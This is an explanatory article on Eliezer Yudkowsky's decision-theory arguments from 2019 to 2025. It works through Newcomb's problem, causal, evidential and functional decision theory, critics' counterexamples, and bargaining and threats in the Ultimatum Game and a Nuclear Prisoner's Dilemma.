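# Eliezer Yudkowsky's decision theory arguments on Twitter/X, 2019 to 2025

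## The Twitter threads and the decision theory behind them

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He also works on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. From 2019 to 2025 he argued about it in posts on Twitter, which became X in 2023.

Yudkowsky's posts return to a few connected questions. The oldest is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. He also wrote about bargaining between agents who can work out how each other reasons, including what share of a gain an agent should hold out for and whether it should ever give in to a threat. He also asked how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would choose, and whether it would have any reason to leave something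 for us. Much of the disagreement is about whether you should treat another agent's prediction of your choice as a settled fact about the world or as something that depends on how you decide.

### What survives of the threads

Many of the posts survive only in quotations, link posts and the arguments about them. Yudkowsky's thread *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) can still be read in full off the platform because he gave permission for a crosspost. It refers to o1 as OpenAI's latest model, and other posts linked to the crosspost from 24 September 2024, so the thread dates from that month. Yudkowsky was answering the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replied that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of such a system's income. He compared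 this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, and argued that people that rich do not hand over $77 merely because they can afford to. The thread is about trade and what powerful optimizers want, and does not mention Newcomb's problem.

Other statements are harder to date or to trace to Twitter. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, an article dated 12 May 2025, opens with a passage in which Yudkowsky says that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock would, unless it faces someone willing to take a loss to punish its way of deciding. He adds that an agent gains nothing by building in a capacity to respond to threats. The article says only that the passage appeared "in a place where I can't ask a follow-up question", which may or may not be Twitter. Yudkowsky's exchange with Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, was certainly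 on Twitter. They discussed whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check. The exchange survives in an undated copy that a forum commenter pasted into a discussion when it was six months old.

A quotation of this kind is decent evidence of what Yudkowsky thought, but poor evidence of when he first thought it, whom he was answering, or what he conceded in the next post. A handful of such quotations cannot show whether his views changed between 2019 and 2025. These gaps matter less for Newcomb's problem because he had set out his position at length before 2019, in papers and essays that are easy to read today. He was also wary of putting technical reasoning into threads, and the derivations appear only in the longer texts. In the thread about the Sun, he gives two fragments of the deeper argument "with some hesitation" and asks readers to rely on the simple version, since in his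 experience people seize on the technical one and misunderstand it.

### Newcomb's problem and its arithmetic

William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You are offered two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already set up the boxes, and she put the million in box B only if she predicted that you would take that box alone. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a version in which the predictor is an alien named Omega who has run the game 67 times without a mistake. According to the entry, Omega's predictions need not involve magic, since people hold strong opinions about the problem and a good enough brain scan might reveal which way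 they lean.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way a person chooses, and let dollars stand for how much the person values each outcome. Then the average takings are:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The two figures are equal when p is 0.5005. Above that, one-boxers do better, so a predictor only slightly more reliable than a coin toss is enough. At 99% accuracy, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use throughout, a one-boxer expects $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. (They print $999,000 at one point, which is a slip.)

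This looks decisive, and a large part of academic philosophy rejects it. A causal theorist can accept every line of the arithmetic as a description of how one-boxers and two-boxers fare on average. Her complaint is that it answers the wrong question. In the sum above, p is the probability that box B is full *given the news* that you take it alone. But the predictor has left, and the box is full or it is empty. Write q for your probability, before you act, that the million is there. Nothing you do now can change the contents, so q has to be the same in both lines:

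- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of q. If you are nearly sure that the predictor took you for a two-boxer and set q at 0.01, you expect $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. If you are sure that the box is full, you expect $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing.

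In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky explains the difference between p and q with a standard pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is about what we would infer from new information. We know Kennedy was shot, so if we learned that Oswald didn't do it, we would look for another gunman. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is about a different course of history, and one can easily believe the first sentence and deny the second. The causal theorist holds that a choice should rest on judgments of the second kind, such as "If I left the $1,000 behind, I would be $1,000 poorer."

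Two-boxers also have a reply to the fact that one-boxers leave with more money. The standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher James Joyce, is that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people. On this view, one-boxers received the million for their disposition, before they chose, and gained nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also considers two-boxing rational, even though one-boxers end up richer.

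### Three rules for choosing

All parties to the dispute over p and q use the same formula. For each available act, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability if she performs the act, and adds up the results. She then performs the act with the highest total. The parties disagree only about what "if she performs the act" means.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, asks her to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, in her own head or in the predictor's. Lightly simplified, Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules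 like this:

- EDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome under the stated condition, x is what the agent has observed, P is her set of probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute do(Act = a), the agent sets Act to a, recalculates the variables downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. When she conditions on the act instead, as in the EDT line, she revises her probabilities for everything that correlates with it, including its causes.

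The FDT line can mention itself without being circular because the inner FDT(P, G, x) is only a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for whatever the calculation outputs, and she can use it before she knows the answer. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the rules with three agents who face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% accurate. Eve follows EDT. She calculates that box B is 99% likely to be full if she takes one box and 1% likely if she takes both, so she takes one. (If Eve were already certain that she would two-box, one-boxing would have probability zero, so she could not condition on it and would two-box.) Carl follows CDT. His graph has no arrow from his act to the contents of box B, so the probability that it is full doesn't change when he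 varies the act, and he takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it typically leaves box B empty and Carl gets $1,000.

Fiona, the FDT agent, uses a graph in which one variable, the output of her decision procedure, affects both her own act and the predictor's forecast of it. When she sets that variable to "one box", the forecast changes with it. Her expected payoffs are the same as Eve's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. She leaves the other $1,000 even though knowing all this about herself makes her 99% sure that the million is there. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure giving a different answer, and in that scenario the predictor very probably foresaw it and left the box empty.

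### Why a prediction is not a symptom

Eve and Fiona both take one box, so Newcomb's problem alone doesn't show why FDT is needed in addition to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares turn to the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem. Carl smokes because smoking does him no harm. Eve abstains because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to remove it. Some refinements of EDT let her smoke, but they also make her take two boxes. Fiona smokes, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

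Fiona is justified in treating the predictor and the lesion differently because of a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly confident that the other does too, because they compute the same function, even though no signal has passed between them. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and you would learn nothing about the other's color by painting one green. A good predictor is related to Fiona as one calculator is to the other, because it has to model her reasoning to forecast her decision. The lesion does not model her reasoning but correlates with smoking through a common cause, so Fiona holds it fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

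The formulas also differ in how they handle observation. CDT and EDT agents take what they have seen as given and choose the best action from there. An FDT agent asks what her procedure should output when it receives that observation, knowing that a predictor may have asked the same question earlier. This makes no difference when box B is opaque. But suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. Carl and Eve then take both boxes, while Fiona still takes only box B, even though she can see the money in both. Many readers who accept one-boxing in the opaque case reject it here, and the dispute between Yudkowsky and the philosophers is mainly about whether those readers are right.

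### From the posts to the papers

Yudkowsky presented a forerunner of FDT in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2010 MIRI paper. Its agent represents herself as a computation that other parts of the world might also be running, which leads her to one-box. The theory failed in some cases, as explained in the notes to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy. One such case is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks you for money after a coin lands against you. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given you a large sum, provided you were the sort of person who pays when asked. FDT and its close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), replaced the earlier theory. In both, the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan of what to do under each possible observation, instead of making a new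 decision after each thing she learns.

Yudkowsky calls the whole family logical decision theory (LDT), and he wrote a set of online introductions to it for different readers. In the one for philosophers, he states the common principle as choosing as if you controlled the logical output of your decision algorithm, and says that no member of the family is clearly ahead of the others. His *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* begins with voting and with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other can only accept it or reject it, and rejection leaves both with nothing.

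These texts supply steps that don't fit in a short post. The 2017 paper derives cooperation without communication from self-interest, while a reader who sees only the claim that it is possible will probably take it for wishful thinking or a claim about good character. In the paper's example, an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two CDT agents reason that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. Two FDT agents reason that the same procedure determines both choices, so they compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis had shown in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin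 in the predictor's place. The argument works only if the agents reason alike, and posts that leave out the derivation tend to leave out that condition too.

Yudkowsky is also more open in the longer texts about what FDT lacks. To use the FDT formula, an agent needs a graph that shows how the rest of the world would differ if her procedure gave another output. But logic fixes a procedure's output on a given input. If it returns "one box", there is no possible world in which the same procedure returns "two boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Fiona therefore needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for working these out. They described finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory, and took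 the graph as given in the meantime. In the introduction for philosophers, which still listed the problem as unsolved in its 2022 version, Yudkowsky argues that much of the literature on CDT has likewise treated causal counterfactuals as self-evident, so FDT is no less formal than CDT treated this way.

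## Should a rational agent take one box?

Yudkowsky argues for one-boxing by judging theories of choice by how well the people who follow them fare. He makes the argument most fully in essays and papers, though his remark that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock applies the same standard. In his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he objects to two-boxers who think themselves more rational than one-boxers yet envy them. The predictor responds only to which boxes people take, not to how they reason. A one-boxer gets the million whether she follows Fiona's rule, Eve's rule or a superstition about transparent boxes, so anyone who envies her choice can make it too. He gives the same answer to Joyce's complaint that the predictor rewards irrational people.

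Yudkowsky and Soares add an argument from commitment. Suppose Carl, their CDT agent, hears that a predictor will examine him tomorrow and offer him the boxes next week. By his own causal reasoning, he should pay today to become a one-boxer, because that will cause the predictor to fill the box. So following CDT sometimes means choosing to stop following it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the correct theory of rationality could be one you would hide from people you love in case they adopted it and did worse.

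Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes the same point without any boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay, and for the agent dying would be as bad as losing $1 million. Once Carl is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so he would refuse. Eve would refuse too, since she already knows that she is safe. The driver sees this coming and usually leaves them both in the desert. Fiona would pay, so she usually gets a ride. The average losses are:

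- An agent who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- An agent who would refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

The prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin becomes harder for CDT if the twin is an exact copy, running the same deterministic program on the same inputs. Then one player can't cooperate while the other defects, but Carl still holds the copy's choice fixed and defects. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point in 1991. He argued that if you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your perfect clone kills one too, and he called this "quasi-causation".

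### Blackmail and two ways of keeping score

Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In his main counterexample, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not earn you a useful reputation. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely bother with people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because the blackmailer is already here.

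FDT's recommendation depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose that ruin would cost you $1 million, and that he has probability e of approaching someone who would refuse and probability 1 − e of approaching someone who would pay. Refusers lose e × $1,000,000 on average, and payers lose about $1. Refusing is cheaper only if e is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer is 99% accurate, refusers lose $10,000 on average, so an FDT agent would pay.

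More generally, Schwarz objects that faring better doesn't show an act to be rational, and that it isn't clear who fares better. Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, followers of CDT lose $1 and followers of FDT lose everything. FDT's followers do better only if the comparison includes people the blackmailer never approached. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent would want to include them. But the engineer could get the same result by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay him, and a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent.

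In January 2019 a reader replied beneath Schwarz's post that a blackmailer who never errs would never approach an FDT agent, so the case in which she loses everything can't arise. If he errs occasionally, the reader argued, that case arises less often than the cases in which FDT saves her from blackmail. Schwarz answered that he had already conceded the point about averages. He preferred to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and said that selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was the right one. Nearly every later exchange returns to the question of which test to use.

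Schwarz also offered a case in which FDT seems to do worse by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and happy. Defenders of FDT reply that the comparison is unfair because the CDT son exists only because his father followed FDT. If father and son always followed the same theory, a CDT father would probably have had no son. This reply defends FDT's average results, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's claim that the man himself has no reason to make his life miserable.

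### The visible bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴), and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should take Left.

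The reason is easier to see from before the prediction. Let D be the amount in dollars that you would give up to avoid this death. The two policies then cost, on average:

- Always take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D
- Always take Right: $100

Left is cheaper as long as D is less than $10²⁶, about a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. Someone who valued her life at less than that would choose Left if she were choosing a policy in advance.

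MacAskill answers that you are choosing after you have seen the bomb, so the average covers cases that you now know are not yours. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most. CDT and EDT both follow it by taking Right, and FDT violates it.

The decision theorist Abram Demski replied in the comments that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite account of how agents get into the situation. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's error rate, and by those odds Left is the best policy. MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by earlier odds. He argued that if you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agreed about the sandwich, since a policy can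 say "hummus if I turn out to like hummus". But in Bomb, a policy of switching to Right on seeing the bomb leads the predictor to set it.

Another commenter noticed that this last point depends on what the simulated you saw, which MacAskill left open. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, you can adopt the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb" at no loss, so a policy-based theory also takes Right. Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the predictor simulated you looking at the bomb.

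I think Guaranteed Payoffs has an implication that many readers won't want to accept. The hitchhiker in the city is also certain of the relevant facts, that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000, so the principle implies that she should keep the money. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to reject the principle and needs another reason for taking Right.

### Does FDT recommend anything?

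*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that we don't know what FDT advises, which the objections so far have assumed we do. It calls the theory "devoid of genuine content". The problem is how to evaluate logical counterfactuals. A predictor's program is rarely an exact copy of yours. Suppose that your procedure returns "one box". To apply FDT, you need to know what the predictor's program would have returned if yours had returned "two boxes". Both outputs are mathematical facts, and it is hard to see how supposing one of them false determines the other. Schwarz had raised a similar worry. Mathematicians do reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but there anything follows from the supposition.

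One possible repair is to calculate the ordinary probability that box B is full, given that your procedure returns "one box". But that turns FDT into a kind of EDT, and the smoking lesion becomes a problem again, since learning that your procedure returns "smoke" is evidence that you have the lesion. FDT needs a link between programs that is stronger than correlation but does not require them to be identical.

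The essay also describes two predictors that always make the same prediction. One checks for a gene that matches two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The other runs a simulation of you that is also 99.9% accurate and is wrong about the same people. FDT seems to recommend two-boxing against the gene test and one-boxing against the simulation, although both predictors would put the same money in the same boxes. A commenter replied that FDT would two-box against both, because a simulation that always matches your genes can't be responding to your decision procedure. The commenter may be right, but if readers who know the theory well disagree about such a simple case, the charge of missing content has some merit.

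MacAskill had raised the same problem in 2019. He argued that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and so predict your choice without running anything like your decision procedure. He also doubted that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He gave the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign means "positive" there, but something different if it means "negative". A reader of the 2026 essay pointed to the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, on which the calculators run one algorithm with different labels. Another suggested a practical test, which counts two programs as linked if working out one's output helps you work out the other's.

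The most common reply builds on Yudkowsky's point that causal theorists take their own counterfactuals for granted. The interventions behind Pearl's "do" operator are hard to define without mentioning causes. David Lewis asks what happens in the nearest possible world where you act differently, which leaves open which world is nearest. I find this reply only partly convincing, because we can test a causal claim by giving a drug to half the patients, but nobody can run a trial in which 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes CDT, EDT and FDT in one formal framework, which makes them easier to compare, but someone still has to decide which processes in the world share a decision rule.

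Demski's reply concedes more, which makes it stronger. He says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term and was vague partly by design. Updateless decision theory, its more concrete relative, ranks policies by their expected value before any observation. For a single player whose possible situations and odds are known, this ranking is well defined and needs no logical counterfactuals. It already covers Bomb and the transparent boxes. The essay makes an exception for programs whose outputs match perfectly, so its objection doesn't apply to the exact copy either. The objection is strongest when two agents reason somewhat alike, as people usually do.

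### Do one-boxers win in practice?

Bentham's Bulldog had already attacked FDT in an August 2023 essay, "Eliezer Yudkowsky is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong". FDT was one of its three main examples, alongside Yudkowsky's views on consciousness and on animals, and the essay relied on Schwarz's and MacAskill's cases. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, mainly about consciousness. He declined to respond to the rest in detail because the essay had opened with personal attacks before supporting them.

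Others took up the argument about functional decision theory and discussed a demon who creates only people it predicts will later cut off their own legs. Bentham's Bulldog was about 95% confident that such a person should keep his legs, but gave one-boxing a 35% chance of being right. He agreed that Yudkowsky's theory would bring its followers more utility in a world where such predictors were common. In a follow-up, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, he wrote that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average, but he didn't think decision theory was about that.

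The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that evolution, competition or training would produce more one-boxers, as might be expected if one-boxers really are better off. He argues that a CDT agent can commit in advance, and that nothing clearly selects for acausal theories such as FDT and EDT, which consider more than an act's effects.

Yudkowsky partly agrees with the point about commitment, noting that causal theorists would commit to one-boxing if they could. A CDT hitchhiker who can bind herself to pay before the driver reads her face gets her ride. It would be odd to reply that she cannot bind herself while urging her to adopt FDT, since adopting FDT would bind her. But a commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) described a limit to commitment. A CDT agent who rewrites herself on Monday does so for the effects, so she will one-box if the predictor examines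 her on Tuesday but still two-box if he examined her on Sunday, even if he foresaw the rewriting.

CDT agents also accept some bets that lose money on average. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Since she can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, a CDT buyer must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to hold the money. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box he buys contains $3 only when the seller was wrong, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses an average of 25 cents. This counts against CDT, but it doesn't favor FDT over EDT, because an EDT buyer also declines to buy.

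How much this matters outside thought experiments depends on how often people face such problems. A reader of a later post by Schwarz argued in 2023 that we face them all the time, because cooperation depends on judging what others will do, and that games that reward two-boxers are rare. Yudkowsky says more cautiously in his introduction for economists that logical decision theory and CDT give extremely similar advice in most of everyday life, and that people can't cooperate as easily as programs that know each other's code, because people can only guess at each other's reasoning. If the theories mostly agree, everyday life can't select strongly between them. Where it does reward keeping promises or defying blackmailers, evolution may have produced that behavior through pride and affection rather than a new decision theory.

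One experiment on a language model points against Yudkowsky's argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* found that Kimi, a Chinese model, moved toward CDT after reinforcement learning in games against a copy of itself. Two copies that cooperated got one point each, and two that defected got nothing. If only one cooperated, it lost a point and the other gained two. A model that cooperates with probability p averages p points, so always cooperating is the best policy. But in any single game, defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. Training that rewards each answer by its score will therefore push the model toward defecting, even though every copy ends up worse off. The experiment covers only one model and one game, but acausal reasoning should have had the advantage in that game.

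### Acts, policies and designs

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the standard that makes an act right with the procedure an agent should use to decide, which philosophers usually distinguish. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill would apply CDT to everything separately, so defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. He doesn't use any of the three theories to make his own decisions, and he expects the best procedure to build into an agent to differ from all of them and to depend on the world and the agent's computing power.

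*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) comes close to a similar division by treating FDT and its relatives as theories about which commitments to make. On that reading, much of the conflict with causal decision theory disappears, because a causal theorist can also favor committing to pay the driver.

Yudkowsky holds that the best policy also settles which act is rational, so an agent should follow it even if she never committed to it. He and causal theorists still disagree about a hitchhiker who never thought about any of this in the desert, got her ride anyway, and is now at the cash machine. Yudkowsky thinks she should pay the $1,000, while causal theorists would have her keep it.

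## Fair offers and threats between agents that predict each other

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's price is fixed at $1,000. But the ride is worth $1 million to the passenger, so the driver could ask for $900,000, and a passenger who pays whatever gets her out of the desert would agree to that too. Yudkowsky has also argued about what such a price should be when each side can predict the other. His longest discussions of this are on a reference page, in a novel and in an answer he wrote for the blogger Scott Alexander.

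### One dollar out of ten

Economists reduce the problem to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares this to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, both gain from any price in between, but there are no competing offers to determine the price.

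Suppose offers come in whole dollars and the proposer offers $1. A CDT responder accepts, because accepting would cause her to gain $1 and refusing would get her nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. An EDT responder accepts too, because once she has seen the offer, refusing is no longer evidence that she will get a better one.

An LDT responder takes into account that the proposer may have predicted her reply before choosing an offer. Against a CDT proposer who can simulate her, her best policy is to refuse anything below $9, and the proposer, seeing this, offers $9. So LDT explains why it can be rational to refuse money. But if both players follow LDT, each would like to make a demand that the other treats as fixed, and the theory doesn't determine which of them succeeds or how much to hold out for.

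### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky fills the gap with an informal rule that starts from a fair share. He uses the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays each player the average of what she adds when the players join in every possible order. Here the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each gets $5. The responder always accepts $5 or more. She accepts $4 with probability just under 5/6 and $3 with probability just under 5/7. With ε standing for a very small number, the proposer can expect:

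- Offering $5: $5
- Offering $4: (5/6 − ε) × $6 = $5 − 6ε
- Offering $3: (5/7 − 2ε) × $7 = $5 − 14ε

In his introduction for economists, Yudkowsky rounds the acceptance probabilities to 83% and 71%, which means a proposer averages $4.98 by trying to keep $6 and $4.97 by trying to keep $7, so she can't gain by offering less than $5. The responder also loses money by sometimes refusing. She averages about $3.33 when offered $4, which is 67 cents less than if she always accepted, and $2.14 when offered $3, which is 86 cents less.

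She could protect herself more simply by refusing every offer below $5, but then two people who disagree by one cent about what is fair would both get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an offer of $4.99 is refused only about once in 500 times. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a passage from his online novel *Project Lawful* in which teachers explain the rule to children and insist that it "isn't about retaliation". The rule is meant to prevent either side from gaining by distorting its idea of what is fair, while keeping losses from honest disagreements as small as possible.

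People who play the game in experiments also turn down low offers, but much more often than Yudkowsky's rule prescribes. The table compares the rule with acceptance rates that he takes from one experimental paper.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Responder's average under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
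| $4 | just under 5/6 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | just under 5/7 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | just under 5/8 | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | just under 5/9 | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

Yudkowsky suggests that people are harsher because some other people are pushovers. Suppose you accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some other responders accept it with probability 90%, which gives her $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is of the second kind and the proposer can't tell them apart, she does best to offer everyone $3. He also points out that people accept $2 far more readily when they know the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more, so they seem to respond to how the proposer chose as well as to the size of their share.

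The rule in this form also works only if there is a single offer. If a proposer can offer an even split after a refusal, she should first try to keep $9. She gets it about 5/9 of the time and $5 otherwise, an average of about $7.22. A responder can prevent this by making her first refusal final, but then she also turns away proposers who return with a better offer because they have learned something new.

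### Muslim voters in Michigan

Alexander published *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* in November 2024. Some Muslims in Michigan were backing Donald Trump for president because they were angry at the Biden administration's support for Israel. They knew Trump supported Israel even more, but hoped the Democrats would work harder for their votes next time. Alexander objected that if a group punishes the candidate it might persuade, it helps the candidate who was too hostile to be worth persuading and gives other candidates a reason to become just as hostile.

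He considered a plan in which each voter would roll a die and vote for Kamala Harris on 1 to 4 and for Trump on 5 or 6, but would offer Harris a guaranteed vote if she changed a policy. That seemed no different from a bloc one-third the size threatening to vote for Trump, so he asked Yudkowsky and printed the answer in full.

Yudkowsky treats the election as an Ultimatum Game in which Harris makes the offer. By the textbook reasoning, she should offer Muslims a policy barely better than Trump's, and they should accept it. His rough guess at a fair offer is one that loses her half as much among other voters as she gains from Muslims. Suppose the bloc could raise her chance of winning by 4 percentage points. A fair concession then lowers her chance by 2 points among other voters, so she comes out 2 points ahead. If she makes a concession that loses her only 1 point, Yudkowsky would have the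 bloc turn out just enough to give her 2 points, so she comes out 1 point ahead. This is harsher than his rule for the $10, since a turnout of just under three-quarters would already leave her slightly worse off than if she had made the fair offer.

Yudkowsky didn't present any of this as rigorous. He conceded that nobody has derived the LDT solution to the Ultimatum Game from first principles, and that he had measured everything by Harris's chances without converting the Muslims' gains into the same unit. He added that CDT can't derive its own standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, either. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so a player has reason to adopt her strategy only if she already expects the other player to adopt his. Even if he is right about CDT, the $5 figure is still an assumption.

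Real elections involve more bargainers. Harris was also dealing with pro-Israel voters, and if she had no stake of her own in the issue, as Alexander assumed, she couldn't keep half the gain from both sides. Alexander admitted he had trouble thinking this part through. He concluded that Muslims should organize but drop the threat, because a party that rewards one group for deserting it will soon face the same demand from all the others.

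### What would you do to a rock?

Yudkowsky accepts that the bloc may hold back some of its votes but calls voting for Trump a threat. If Muslims want to show how many of them turn out, he suggests pairing each Trump vote with a Harris vote so that the two cancel. Alexander asked him why the difference matters, since a lost vote and a vote for the other side both reduce Harris's lead. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a buyer who values her life at $1 billion and is negotiating for an artwork that would gain her $1 million. A 10% chance that the seller refuses the deal costs her $100,000 on average, and so does a 0.01% chance that he shoots her. He held that she should still respond differently to the two.

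He explained why in a comment beneath Alexander's post. The comment contains the passage about rocks that *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quoted in May 2025 without naming its source, so the passage was not originally a tweet. His test is to imagine the other party as a rock that can't respond to you. If Harris were a rock, Muslims who prefer her to Trump would have no reason to vote for him. Voting for Trump makes sense for them only if she might give in, and she is better off being someone who won't. An offer of votes in exchange for policy is different because she gains from being able to respond to it.

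The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma is a numerical example of this. It adds a third button, Nuke, to the usual two, and if either player presses it, both get −100. Yudkowsky's comment doesn't specify the other payoffs, so those in the table come from *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an older post in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong credits the example to Yudkowsky. The table lists your payoff first.

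| | They cooperate | They defect | They nuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| You nuke | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

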